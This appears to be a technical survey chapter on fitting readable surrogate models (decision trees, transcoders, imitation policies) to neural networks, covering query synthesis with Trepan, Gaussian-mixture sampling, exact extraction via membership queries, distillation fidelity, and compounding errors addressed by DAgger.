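*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses FineWeb, a collection of web pages, to compare transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP. It measures the KL divergence between each replacement model's next-token probabilities and the original network's, which is 0 when they match and grows as they differ more. Keeping only the top neurons gave poor results on its own. With a trained linear correction added to each layer's output, these models had lower KL divergence than the transcoder versions, even though they reconstructed the individual MLP outputs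 less accurately. The pattern held across several model families. A transcoder's reconstruction error is therefore an unreliable guide to how closely the whole replacement model matches the original network, even on a single kind of text.

The comparison gives the neurons an advantage. The researchers trained the linear corrections on FineWeb, which they also used for the test, and partly to reduce KL divergence. The transcoders received no such correction. On conversations or computer code, the corrections might help less, and the ranking could change. Running the same replacement models on those texts would show whether it does.

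## Growing a surrogate tree on newly generated inputs

Researchers can train transcoders on billions of tokens, but an analyst who fits a tree to a thousand loan applications soon runs short of data, because every split divides the applications that reach it. After five rounds of even splits, each of the 32 leaves holds about 31 applications, and after seven rounds, each of the 128 leaves holds about 8. Craven and Shavlik note that splits near the bottom of a tree are often poor because so few examples reach them.

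Suppose that in one part of the tree the network's decision changes at an income of 52,000, and the nearest applicants there earn 45,000 and 65,000. The tree puts its threshold midway, at 55,000, and disagrees with the network about everyone who earns between 52,000 and 55,000. The analyst can invent applicants with incomes between 45,000 and 65,000 and run the network on them. This is query synthesis, and it becomes active sampling when the partly built tree determines which inputs to generate.

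### Trepan

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, Trepan, generates new examples when too few training examples reach a node. In their experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples, real or generated, before choosing a split. If only 31 training examples reach a node, for instance, Trepan generates at least 969 more and uses the network to label them.

Each generated input must satisfy every condition on the path from the root to the node, such as "debt is at most 40% of income" and "income is at least 20,000". Within those limits, Trepan draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. It uses the observed frequencies for categorical features such as home ownership, and a kernel density estimate for numeric features such as income. This estimate is a smooth curve made by adding up small bell curves centred on the observed values.

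Drawing features separately ignores the relations between them, so Trepan might generate a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, partly remedies this by having Trepan re-estimate the distributions from the training examples that reach a node, provided a statistical test finds that the new distributions differ from those used higher in the tree. In the under-25 branch of a split on age, for example, the values for work experience would then come only from applicants under 25.

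Trepan also chooses which node to expand next. It picks the node with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node $n$, and fidelity is estimated on those inputs alone. A node that 20% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.02. A node that 2% of inputs reach, with 60% fidelity, scores only 0.008, so Trepan expands the more common node first. Craven and Shavlik limited trees to 15 internal nodes (those that contain a test), so Trepan might never return to the rarer one. If a shift then sends half of all inputs there, the tree disagrees with the network on at least 20% of inputs.

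On held-out records, fidelity on Craven and Shavlik's four tasks ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. In his thesis, Craven used at least 10,000 examples per node and allowed 31 internal nodes, and fidelity on six tasks ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. Part of this success comes from Trepan's node tests. A single node can check, for instance, whether at least two of three conditions hold, which would take several ordinary splits.

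### What the queries contributed

Craven repeated the extractions without queries, using only the training examples, labelled by the network. Fidelity was clearly lower on three of the six tasks. On two of these, diagnosing heart disease and recognising a type of DNA sequence, it often fell as the tree grew, a sign that the lower splits were fitting noise. The queries made little difference on two other tasks, one of which already had 20,000 examples.

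On the remaining task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, queries lowered fidelity from over 95% to 89.3%. The features in these records depend on one another in many known ways, and Craven concludes that sampling them independently produced misleading examples. Re-estimating the distributions at each node made almost no difference on any of the six tasks, including this one.

Unrealistic queries can also be useful. In the example with two perfectly correlated features, the network uses $x_2$, but a tree fitted to the data could equally use $x_1$. Suppose there are 300 training examples and Trepan adds 700 queries, drawing the two features separately. A split on $x_2$ sorts all 1,000 correctly, while a split on $x_1$ sorts the 300 real examples but only about half of the queries correctly, or about 650 in total. Trepan therefore picks $x_2$, and the tree stays faithful if the correlation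 later disappears. With 1,000 training examples, Trepan would add no queries at the root, and the two splits would score equally well.

Craven also tried drawing queries uniformly from the whole input space. This lowered fidelity considerably on three tasks, most of all on the telephone data, where Trepan used its splits on regions with hardly any real records. But the test records came from the same source as the training records, so the comparison favoured queries that resembled the training data. Craven considers uniform queries reasonable for someone who wants equally high fidelity everywhere. He designed Trepan to match the network where data are likely because he expected that a small tree often could not match it everywhere.

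### Sampling inside a leaf

Bastani and colleagues use a model of the data that can represent some of the relations between features. They fit a mixture of axis-aligned Gaussians, which divides the population into groups. Within each group, every feature has its own normal distribution and is independent of the others. The density of the fitted mixture, $\tilde{P}$, is

$$\tilde{p}(x) = \sum_j \phi_j \prod_i \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_{ji}, \sigma_{ji}^2)$$

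where $\phi_j$ is the share of the population in group $j$, and $\mu_{ji}$ and $\sigma_{ji}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $i$ in that group. One group might contain young applicants with low incomes and another older applicants with high incomes, so age and income rise together in the mixture although they are independent within each group.

The conditions on the path to a leaf define a box, in which each feature $x_i$ lies between a lower limit $s_i$ and an upper limit $t_i$. The algorithm draws inputs directly from the part of the mixture inside the box:

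1. For each group, calculate the probability that an input belongs to the group and falls in the box, $\phi_j \prod_i \big[\Phi\big(\tfrac{t_i - \mu_{ji}}{\sigma_{ji}}\big) - \Phi\big(\tfrac{s_i - \mu_{ji}}{\sigma_{ji}}\big)\big]$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
2. Choose a group at random, in proportion to these probabilities.
3. Draw each feature from that group's normal distribution, cut off at the limits of the box.

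Suppose 70% of applicants belong to a young group with a mean income of 30,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000. The other 30% belong to an older group with a mean of 70,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. In a leaf for incomes above 60,000, the older group supplies 99.5% of the queries, so nearly all of them also have ages typical of that group.

The algorithm runs the network on these inputs and uses the results to choose a split. It measures how mixed the network's labels are in a box $C$ by the Gini impurity, weighted by the probability of the box:

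$$H(C) = \tilde{P}(C)\Big(1 - \sum_y \tilde{P}\big(f(x) = y \mid C\big)^2\Big)$$

The gain from a split is the impurity of the leaf minus the impurities of its two parts. If a leaf holds 10% of the mixture and the network approves 60% of the applicants in it, its impurity is $0.1 \times 0.48 = 0.048$. Suppose a split divides the leaf in half, and the network approves everyone in one half and 20% in the other. The impurities of the halves are 0 and $0.05 \times 0.32 = 0.016$, so the gain is 0.032. The algorithm always splits the leaf with the highest gain, and stops when the tree reaches its size limit or the highest gain is zero.

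Like Trepan's rule, this one favours common inputs. Splitting a leaf with 0.5% of the mixture can gain at most 0.0025, even if the tree is wrong about half the applicants in it, whereas splitting a leaf with 40% can gain up to 0.0157 when the tree is wrong about only 2% of its applicants. A tree with a tight size limit may therefore contain rare leaves with very low fidelity, even though the algorithm could generate any number of queries there.

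### Comparison with born-again trees

In 1996, Breiman and Shang proposed growing trees on generated data and called them born-again trees. *A Comparison of Single Tree Models* (Jiang, 2022) describes their procedure as copying a random record from the data and, with some probability, replacing a feature's value with one from another record. The complex model then labels the result.

Born-again trees use rejection sampling, which draws inputs from the whole distribution and keeps only those that reach a given node. If an input has a one-in-four chance of passing each of five successive tests, only about 0.1% of draws reach the node after them. Getting 1,000 usable inputs then takes about a million draws, whereas sampling directly inside the box defined by those tests takes 1,000.

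Bastani and colleagues compared their method with born-again trees, using the same Gaussian mixture for both so that neither had a better model of the data. They extracted ten trees with each method and counted how often corresponding nodes in two trees had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, the similarity was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for born-again trees. With 20,000, the figures were 0.67 and 0.25. The source model was a random forest that predicts diabetes, so these results may not carry over to neural networks.

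A third of the nodes still differed between extractions at the larger sample size. *Approximation Trees* (2018) also extracts trees from random forests, and checks at each node whether it has generated enough inputs to identify the best split. Raising the limit on generated inputs from 10,000 towards a million per node made the trees' structure much more consistent. When two splits are almost equally good on generated data, a small sample can favour either, and the resulting trees may behave differently after a distribution shift.

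### Results for neural networks

The main comparison is with CART, a standard algorithm for growing trees. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a shorter account of the same method, fitted CART to the training records with the source model's labels and limited both kinds of tree to 31 nodes. The results for neural networks from both papers, measured against the network's outputs on test records, are:

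| Task | Measure | Tree with new queries | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skin disease** | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| **Prostate cancer** | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| **Wine origin** | F1 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| **Breast cancer** | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| **Student grades** | Mean squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| **Car fuel economy** | Mean squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |

The trees grown with new queries did better than CART on every task, including those where the source model was a random forest or a control policy, though the small differences on wine and breast cancer could be chance. The datasets have only 97 to 569 records, so CART had very little data for its lower splits. The advantage would probably be smaller with tens of thousands of records, as it was for Trepan.

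Even with more queries, the trees did not match the networks closely on every task. For student grades, which run up to 20, the mean squared error between tree and network was 4.27, a typical gap of about 2.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for CART. When the source model was a random forest trained on the same data, the mean squared error was only 0.40, perhaps because a forest is itself made of trees and is therefore easier for a single tree to imitate.

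### What the convergence theorem proves

Bastani and colleagues prove that their extracted tree $\hat{T}$ approaches a particular tree $T^*$ as the number of samples per node grows. $T^*$ is the tree that the same step-by-step procedure would grow if it could calculate every gain exactly under the fitted mixture. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is a number of samples $n$ large enough that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

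$$\Pr_{x \sim \tilde{P}}\big[\hat{T}(x) \neq T^*(x)\big] \leq \epsilon$$

The proof works down from the root, which every input reaches in both trees. If almost the same inputs reach a node in both, the estimated gains there are close to the exact ones. The theorem assumes the best split is unique, so the estimated threshold must also be close to the exact one, and almost the same inputs reach the next nodes. The theorem also assumes that the mixture's density is continuous, bounded and zero outside a finite region, which requires cutting off the Gaussians' tails. It gives no bound on how large $n$ must be.

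The theorem does not bound how far $T^*$ is from the network. Suppose two features are independent with standard normal distributions, and the network approves an applicant if $2x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$. If the tree can have only two leaves, $T^*$ splits at $x_1 = 0$ and agrees with the network on 85% of inputs. With more samples, the extracted tree gets closer to $T^*$, so its fidelity approaches 85% rather than 100%. A larger tree could agree with the network more often, but it would be harder for the analyst to read.

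The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn from $\tilde{P}$, so it puts no limit on how much the two trees differ elsewhere.

### Queries that stay close to the training data

Both algorithms generate inputs from a model of the training data, so they mainly fill gaps within the fitting distribution. Suppose incomes in the mixture average 50,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000. Even in a leaf for incomes above 60,000, only about one query in a million has an income above 150,000. The leaf's label depends almost entirely on applicants who earn slightly more than 60,000, but the tree also applies it to those who earn more than 150,000.

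A better model of the data can make the queries less informative about new combinations of features. Take the network that scores applicants by the lower of their income and savings ratings, which are nearly equal in the data. A mixture with many narrow groups can reproduce this relation, but it almost never generates an applicant with an excellent income and no savings. A single broad group would generate such applicants but describe the real ones badly. Bastani and colleagues suggest more expressive input distributions as future work. These might raise fidelity on the original population without improving it on a new one.

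The comparisons with CART and born-again trees do not measure fidelity after a shift, because the test records came from the same datasets as the training records. Bastani and colleagues also had diabetes records from a second healthcare provider, where 10% of patients had a diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, compared with 1% at the first. They trained a new forest on the second provider's records and extracted a new tree from it, but did not report how well the original tree matched the original forest on those patients.

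Craven's thesis contains a rare test of this kind. The source network controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether a car should stop at a floor or continue. Craven grew a tree from 30 simulated hours in which passengers only travelled down, then measured its agreement with the network under three kinds of traffic:

| Traffic | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| **Down only** | 89.4% |
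| **Down and up** | 90.8% |
| **Down, with twice as much up** | 91.9% |

Fidelity rose slightly, although the tree had only four internal nodes. A shift therefore does not always reduce fidelity, but this result comes from one tree for one network, and the network controlled the elevators during the tests. Fidelity may have risen because the decisions were easier. Under downward traffic, most disagreements occurred when the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally, so fidelity would rise if upward traffic produced fewer of these close decisions. Craven did not test a tree grown without queries on the new traffic, so it is unclear whether the queries helped.

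## Where to query the network and what wider coverage costs

Trepan and the algorithm by Bastani and colleagues draw their queries from models of the training data, so they gather little information about how the network behaves far from that data. An analyst who expects a shift can spread queries over the whole input space, use a better generator, collect records from the new population, or search near the network's decision boundaries. But a small surrogate cannot match the network everywhere, so adding queries in one region can reduce its fidelity in another.

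### Uniform queries

Uniform sampling is equally likely to query any combination of feature values, whether or not that combination appears in the data. If a network scores applicants by the lower of their income and savings ratings, a few dozen uniform queries over the two ratings will include applicants with high income and no savings, and so reveal that the two ratings interact.

With many features, almost all uniform queries land far from real records. Suppose there are 12 features, and real applicants nearly always fall in the middle half of each feature's range. A uniform query falls in the middle half on all 12 features with probability $(1/2)^{12}$, or 1 in 4,096, so only about 24 of 100,000 queries resemble real applicants even by this loose standard. The other queries cover the rest of the space sparsely. Dividing each range into three parts makes 531,441 cells, more than five for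 every query.

High fidelity on uniform inputs therefore guarantees little about fidelity on a particular population. If the new applicants are spread evenly over that middle region, they are 4,096 times as dense there as the uniform queries, so a surrogate that disagrees with the network on 0.02% of uniform inputs could disagree with it on 82% of these applicants. Craven's uniform queries lowered fidelity on held-out records, which is a milder effect of the same kind.

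### Generated inputs that resemble the data

A generator avoids most of these wasted queries by imitating real records. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, give a bound that separates what more queries can improve from what they cannot. Let $R$ be the distribution of the $m$ queries $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and let the loss $\ell$ be at most 1. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

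$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell(g(x), f(x))\big] \leq \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ell(g(x_k), f(x_k)) + \sqrt{\frac{V + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \|Q - R\|_1$$

where $V$ grows with the complexity of the surrogate family. They state the bound for the original population, but the proof works for any target distribution, including a shifted one.

The first term is the measured loss on the queries, and the second shrinks as the analyst makes more queries. The third is the distance between the query distribution and the target distribution, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they do not overlap. More queries from the same generator never reduce this distance. If the generator reproduces $P$ exactly but $Q$ does not overlap $P$, the bound is at least 2, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

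Fakoor and colleagues point out that estimating the full distribution of the data is at least as hard as the original prediction task. Their method instead estimates the distribution of each feature given all the others. It then uses Gibbs sampling, which starts from a real record and redraws the features one at a time. After one round, the new record is still close to real data. Further rounds add variety but also accumulate estimation errors. Across 30 datasets, simpler models trained with these inputs were significantly more accurate than the same kinds of model trained only on the original data. These models were boosted trees, forests and networks, and the scores measured accuracy, so the gain for readable surrogates may differ.

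As with a Gaussian mixture, though, the more accurately this method imitates the data, the less often it separates features that always move together.

### Inputs from the new population

If the analyst can draw her queries from $Q$ itself, the distance term is zero. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) recommends having the network label extra inputs when unlabelled data are plentiful, since trees need many examples. But Fakoor and colleagues note that extra unlabelled records are usually unavailable for tabular data. For example, a lender has no applications from a new city until it opens there.

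Boix-Adserà (2024) shows in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that if the surrogate family can match every possible source network as closely as desired, a number of inputs proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ is enough to get disagreement below $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For 1% disagreement and 95% confidence, this is about 300 times a constant, however large the two families of models are. The result does not provide a fast way to find the surrogate, and it does not apply to a ten-leaf tree that cannot match the network. Finding the best tree in that case may take many more inputs, and for some families of models no finite number is enough.

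A sample from the new population, like any sample, contains few members of rare groups and may not resemble the population after the next shift.

### Queries near a decision boundary

A classifier's label changes only at its decision boundary, so queries near the boundary can be very informative. Suppose a network approves applicants whose income is above some threshold between 0 and 200,000. By repeatedly querying the midpoint of the range and keeping the half that contains the change, an analyst can locate the threshold to within 100 in 11 queries. An analyst who queried at random would need thousands of queries to get about the same precision.

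*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) uses a related method for models with many features. The method generates random inputs, picks the one closest to the current surrogate's decision boundary, gets its label from the source model and refits the surrogate. On support vector machines, this was 5 to 224 times as efficient as an earlier method.

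The search can stay too close to the surrogate's existing boundary. If the network also rejects applicants with incomes between 150,000 and 160,000, the midpoint search misses this because its first query, at 100,000, returns "approve" and the search then skips all higher incomes. With 12 features, the boundary is an 11-dimensional surface, and covering it closely is nearly as hard as covering the whole space.

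Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, found evidence that variety in a surrogate's training inputs can matter more than closeness to the decision boundary. They fitted surrogates to counterfactuals, which are inputs altered until the source model's label changes. Varied counterfactuals gave higher fidelity than the closest possible ones, which lie at the boundary. The source models were trees and forests.

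### When queries identify a model exactly

In learning theory, a membership query is a request to label any input the learner chooses, even one with zero probability in the data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues review what such queries can achieve when the learner knows which family the source model belongs to. A linear model with $d$ features can be recovered with only $d + 1$ queries. The analyst sets all the features to zero to get the constant, then raises each one by 1 in turn to get its weight. This works however strongly the features are correlated in the data.

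If a linear model returns only "yes" or "no", the analyst can approximate its weights but not recover them exactly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested an algorithm that needed about 900 queries to estimate the weights of a 64-feature model, scaled to length 1, to within 0.0001. Another algorithm learns trees with yes-or-no features, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and the desired precision. Its guarantee bounds the average error over uniform inputs.

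A surrogate usually breaks the main assumption, because the network is not a member of the surrogate's family. Take the network that returns $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The three queries that would identify a linear model give

$$f(0,0) = f(1,0) = f(0,1) = 0$$

so the linear surrogate returns 0 for everyone. At $(3, 3)$ the network returns 3.

A learner that searches among ReLU networks instead can recover some small ones exactly. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove this for nearly all networks with one hidden layer and for many with two. Their algorithm looks for the places where the output bends. In the earlier one-input example, queries show that the network follows $x$ around $x = 1$ and $6 - x$ around $x = 5$. These lines cross at $x = 3$, so the bend must be there. With more inputs, the algorithm compares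 the linear formulas on the two sides of a bend to find the flat surface on which a unit switches on or off.

In *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) drop the conditions on the weights but recover the network only approximately, with error measured over normally distributed inputs. Both methods produce another network. Daniely and Granot's copy matches the source on every input, including those far from the data, but is no easier to interpret.

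An exact surrogate can be readable only if the network computes something simple. Boix-Adserà studies networks that implicitly compute a small tree, and assumes that a weighted sum of the network's internal activations can reproduce each of the tree's intermediate results. An algorithm can then extract an equivalent tree, in time that grows polynomially with the tree's size if the inputs are uniform and yes-or-no. For arbitrary input distributions, the bound on running time grows with $2^r$, where $r$ is the tree's depth. In experiments, the algorithm extracted trees from networks trained to reproduce trees, but Boix-Adserà does not expect arbitrary networks to reduce to simpler models.

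### Exact copies of trees and forests

Khouna and colleagues achieve exact equivalence for trees and forests. They assume access to an oracle that finds the closest input with a different label inside any chosen region, or reports that there is none. Their algorithm starts with the whole input space and repeats these steps:

1. Query the source model at the centre of a region.
2. Ask the oracle for the closest input in the region with a different label.
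3. If there is one, split the region at the changed value of each feature that differs. If there is none, make the region a leaf.

Suppose the centre is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the oracle returns $(0.5, 0.4)$. Only the second feature has changed, so the algorithm splits the region at $x_2 = 0.4$. When no regions remain, the extracted tree agrees with the source model on every input.

They measured fidelity on 3,000 uniform inputs and on test records, and both showed the same trends. Their algorithm reached 100% fidelity with far fewer queries than the alternatives. In the worst case, however, the number of queries grows as $(n/p)^p$ for a source with $n$ distinct thresholds on $p$ features, which is 10,000 for 40 thresholds on 4 features and 10 billion for 100 thresholds on 10.

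The method does not carry over to neural networks. A forest changes its label only at thresholds on single features, so a finite number of splits can reproduce it. A network might approve applicants when $x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$, and no finite number of such splits reproduces that diagonal boundary. The oracle is also much more powerful than a query to the network, because one oracle answer can rule out a different label for infinitely many inputs in a region, while a query checks a single input.

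Even for forests, the smallest exactly equivalent tree may be too large to read. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method that finds this tree for any forest. Just deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### What more queries achieved in practice

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* shows that a copy can become less accurate as it imitates the original network more closely. As the researchers added more synthetic images to the training data, the copy agreed with the original more often on test images, but its accuracy fell. With few synthetic images, the copy had been more accurate than the original. When the original was a combination of three networks, which is more accurate than a single network, adding synthetic images raised both agreement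 and accuracy.

The copy found a wider range of inputs harder to fit. When the researchers rotated the training pictures, turned them upside down and changed their colours, the copy matched the original on only about 60% of the altered pictures. Yet it agreed with the original on ordinary test images more often than some copies that had fitted their own training pictures better. Difficult queries may therefore still be useful even when agreement on them is low.

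They also compared pictures that the source networks had been trained on with an equal number of new ones. The new pictures gave higher fidelity but lower accuracy. Even the best agreement was only about 85%, and some of that was not due to imitation, since copies of a different, independently trained source often agreed with the original source almost as much. An analyst can run the same check by fitting a second surrogate to another network trained on the same records. If the second surrogate matches the first network as well as the first surrogate does, the fidelity score mostly reflects what any good model of the data would predict.

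*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds that fidelity matters more for accuracy when data are scarce. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, copies trained on 10% of the photographs were right 61% of the time, against 35% for networks trained on the true labels of the same photographs. When all the photographs were used, the copies' advantage was only 2 points. Across dataset sizes, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in fidelity. The gains shrank when the copy received only the original's top label instead of its full set of probabilities, so an analyst who can record those probabilities should probably do so.

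The link is weaker for language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) even found that, on one set of arithmetic problems, models that agreed more with their source tended to do worse (rank correlation −0.63). That study compared models of different sizes, while the image study varied the amount of data, so both results can be right.

### How many leaves wide coverage takes

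All these copies were networks with many adjustable weights. A readable tree has a much tighter limit, which a simple calculation can show. Suppose the network returns the sum of $d$ features, each between 0 and 10, and the tree has to be within 0.1 of it everywhere. In a leaf with sides $w_1, \dots, w_d$, the sum varies by $w_1 + \dots + w_d$, and the best constant is off by half of that at the extremes. The sides can therefore add up to at most 0.2. The largest such leaf has equal sides of $0.2/d$, so the number of leaves must be at least

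$$\left(\frac{10}{0.2/d}\right)^d = (50d)^d$$

An even grid achieves exactly this number:

| Features | Leaves needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 3,375,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 billion |

With three features and only ten leaves, some leaf must cover at least a tenth of the cube, and its sides add up to at least 13.9. The tree must therefore be off by about 7 somewhere, on an output that runs from 0 to 30, no matter which queries are chosen.

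If the three features are always equal in the data, the records lie on a line, and a tree that splits only on $x_1$ can stay within 0.1 of the network on every record with 150 leaves. But at $(10, 0, 0)$ the network returns 10 and this tree returns 29.9. Achieving the same precision across the whole cube takes 22,500 times as many leaves.

Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, prove a related result for trees that learn from noisy data. When the true function is a sum of smooth curves, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows at least exponentially with the number of curves, even with the best possible splits, because each leaf averages only its own samples without using information from other leaves about the overall pattern. An additive surrogate can match the sum of three features exactly with three slopes,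 but it cannot match a network that takes their minimum. Every family of readable surrogates has such limits unless the network happens to share its form.

The mix of queries decides where the errors go. Suppose the network returns its single input, $f(x) = x$, the original data run from 0 to 2, and the tree has 20 leaves. If it minimises the mean squared gap on the queries, its largest errors are about:

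| Queries | Error from 0 to 2 | Error from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **All from 0 to 2** | 0.05 | 8.05 |
| **90% from 0 to 2, the rest from 2 to 10** | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| **Uniform from 0 to 10** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, only a tenth of the queries lie outside the original range, but 11 of the 20 leaves cover that region. Querying this way doubles a small error on familiar inputs and removes most of a very large one elsewhere, which is a good tradeoff if the analyst expects a shift. The tradeoff gets much worse with more features. Widening every range from a width of 2 to a width of 10 multiplies the volume by 5 for one feature, by 125 for three and by about 244 million for twelve. The analyst then has to choose which parts of the new volume matter. With a robust method such as ROPE, she makes the same choice through the set of allowed shifts.

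### Whether unrealistic inputs matter

Researchers disagree about whether a network's outputs on unrealistic inputs are worth explaining. Most of the debate concerns Shapley values, which some methods compute by combining feature values from different records, but the arguments apply to surrogates too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation", because training never covered them. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that tends to output "dog" when many random pixels are black. A small surrogate fitted to such pictures could use one of its few rules to capture this quirk, which would never matter for real photographs.

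Someone can also exploit unrealistic queries to hide what a network does. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an experiment with models that relied only on sensitive features, such as race, for realistic inputs. Researchers changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, and the explanations then gave the sensitive features no weight. A lender could similarly use a network that discriminates against real applicants but follows a harmless rule on artificial ones. A surrogate fitted mainly to artificial queries would describe the harmless rule.

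Queries that look realistic cannot show which features a network uses. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) points out that if $d$ hidden factors generate $n$ features, the data satisfy $n - d$ constraints. For example, two features that are always equal satisfy the constraint $x_1 = x_2$, and any query that distinguishes them has to break it. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that, under mild assumptions, a classifier can agree with another on all realistic data and still have almost any chosen gradient-based explanation, so an analyst who queries only realistic data cannot tell the two apart.

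Whether an input is realistic also depends on the population. A high earner who rents may be absent from the lender's old records but common in the next city, whereas a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience will not apply anywhere. It is worth using some of the surrogate's leaves to cover the first applicant, but usually not the second. Automatically restricting queries to plausible inputs requires a model of which inputs are plausible, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that someone then has to check that model too.

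The analyst can also use unusual queries without fitting the surrogate to them. In the example of the correlated features, a few queries where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs are enough to choose between a tree that splits on $x_1$ and one that splits on $x_2$, without adding leaves. If the network's outputs at those points follow neither feature consistently, neither tree is safe to use once the features are no longer correlated.

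## Surrogate policies that change the inputs they meet

In the cases so far, something outside the surrogate changed its inputs, such as a lender's move to a new city. When a surrogate controls a machine or plays a game, its own outputs change its inputs. A policy is a rule that picks an action from the current state, and the action helps determine the next state. If a readable policy replaces a network, each disagreement can lead to a state that the network would never have reached and that was missing from the data used to fit the surrogate. Craven's elevator test avoided this problem because the network stayed in control.

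Suppose an analyst fits a surrogate to records of the network acting as the controller. The fitting distribution $P$ is then the distribution of states that the network visits, and the shifted distribution $Q$ is the distribution of states that the surrogate visits when it is in control. Refitting the surrogate therefore also changes $Q$.

### A pole that tips too far

In a simplified example, a pole's lean doubles at every step, minus the amount a push removes. Gusts tip the pole by up to 1 degree. The network always pushes by twice the current lean, so the pole is upright one step later, and the records contain no lean above 1 degree.

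A tree fitted to these records has a single leaf for all leans above 0.2 degrees. The recorded leans in that leaf average 0.4 degrees, so it returns a push of 0.8. The tree can recover from any lean below 0.8 degrees. After a gust of 1 degree, however, this happens:

| Step | Lean under the tree | Tree's push | Network's push at that lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
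| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 |

After one step the lean is outside the fitting data, and the difference between the two pushes keeps growing. The network could still keep the pole from falling if it took over at any row of the table. If only 1% of gusts exceed 0.8 degrees, held-out records contain few such cases, but a run of 100 gusts has a 63% chance of including at least one.

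### How fast the cost can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound the damage from such compounding errors. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share $\epsilon$ of the states that the network visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(g) \leq J(f) + T^2\epsilon$$

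The chance of at least one disagreement in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. After the first disagreement, the surrogate may be in unfamiliar states and incur the maximum loss at each of up to $T$ remaining steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a second bound, for which $\epsilon$ is the disagreement on states that the surrogate itself visits:

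$$J(g) \leq J(f) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network controls every later step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the first bound limits the extra cost to 100, which is uninformative because the total cost can't exceed 100. The second limits it to 1 if $u$ is 1.

Whether $u$ is small depends on the task. It is at most 1 if the cost counts disagreements, and it stays small if the network can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one wrong push can drop the pole for good, $u$ can be close to $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

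Real losses often fall between these figures. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The model errs 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous item. When it uses its own previous answer instead, an error can make the following answers wrong until another error cancels it. By Kääriäinen's formula, the model then makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 1 when it is given the correct items.

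Later theory is more favourable to fitting surrogates on the network's own runs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that with a logarithmic loss and a deterministic policy that is the same at every step, the performance gap between the surrogate and the network can grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. But their main results assume that the candidate policies include the one being imitated. A family of small trees almost never contains the network, so the older warning still applies to most readable surrogates.

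### DAgger: fitting on the surrogate's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation):

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a surrogate to them.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the network for the action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

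After a set number of rounds, the analyst keeps the surrogate that performed best in validation. In the pole example, the first tree reaches leans of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4 degrees. The network labels them with pushes of 2.4, 3.2 and 4.8, so the next tree can learn to push harder at those leans. This is a form of active sampling in which the surrogate's mistakes determine which states the network labels.

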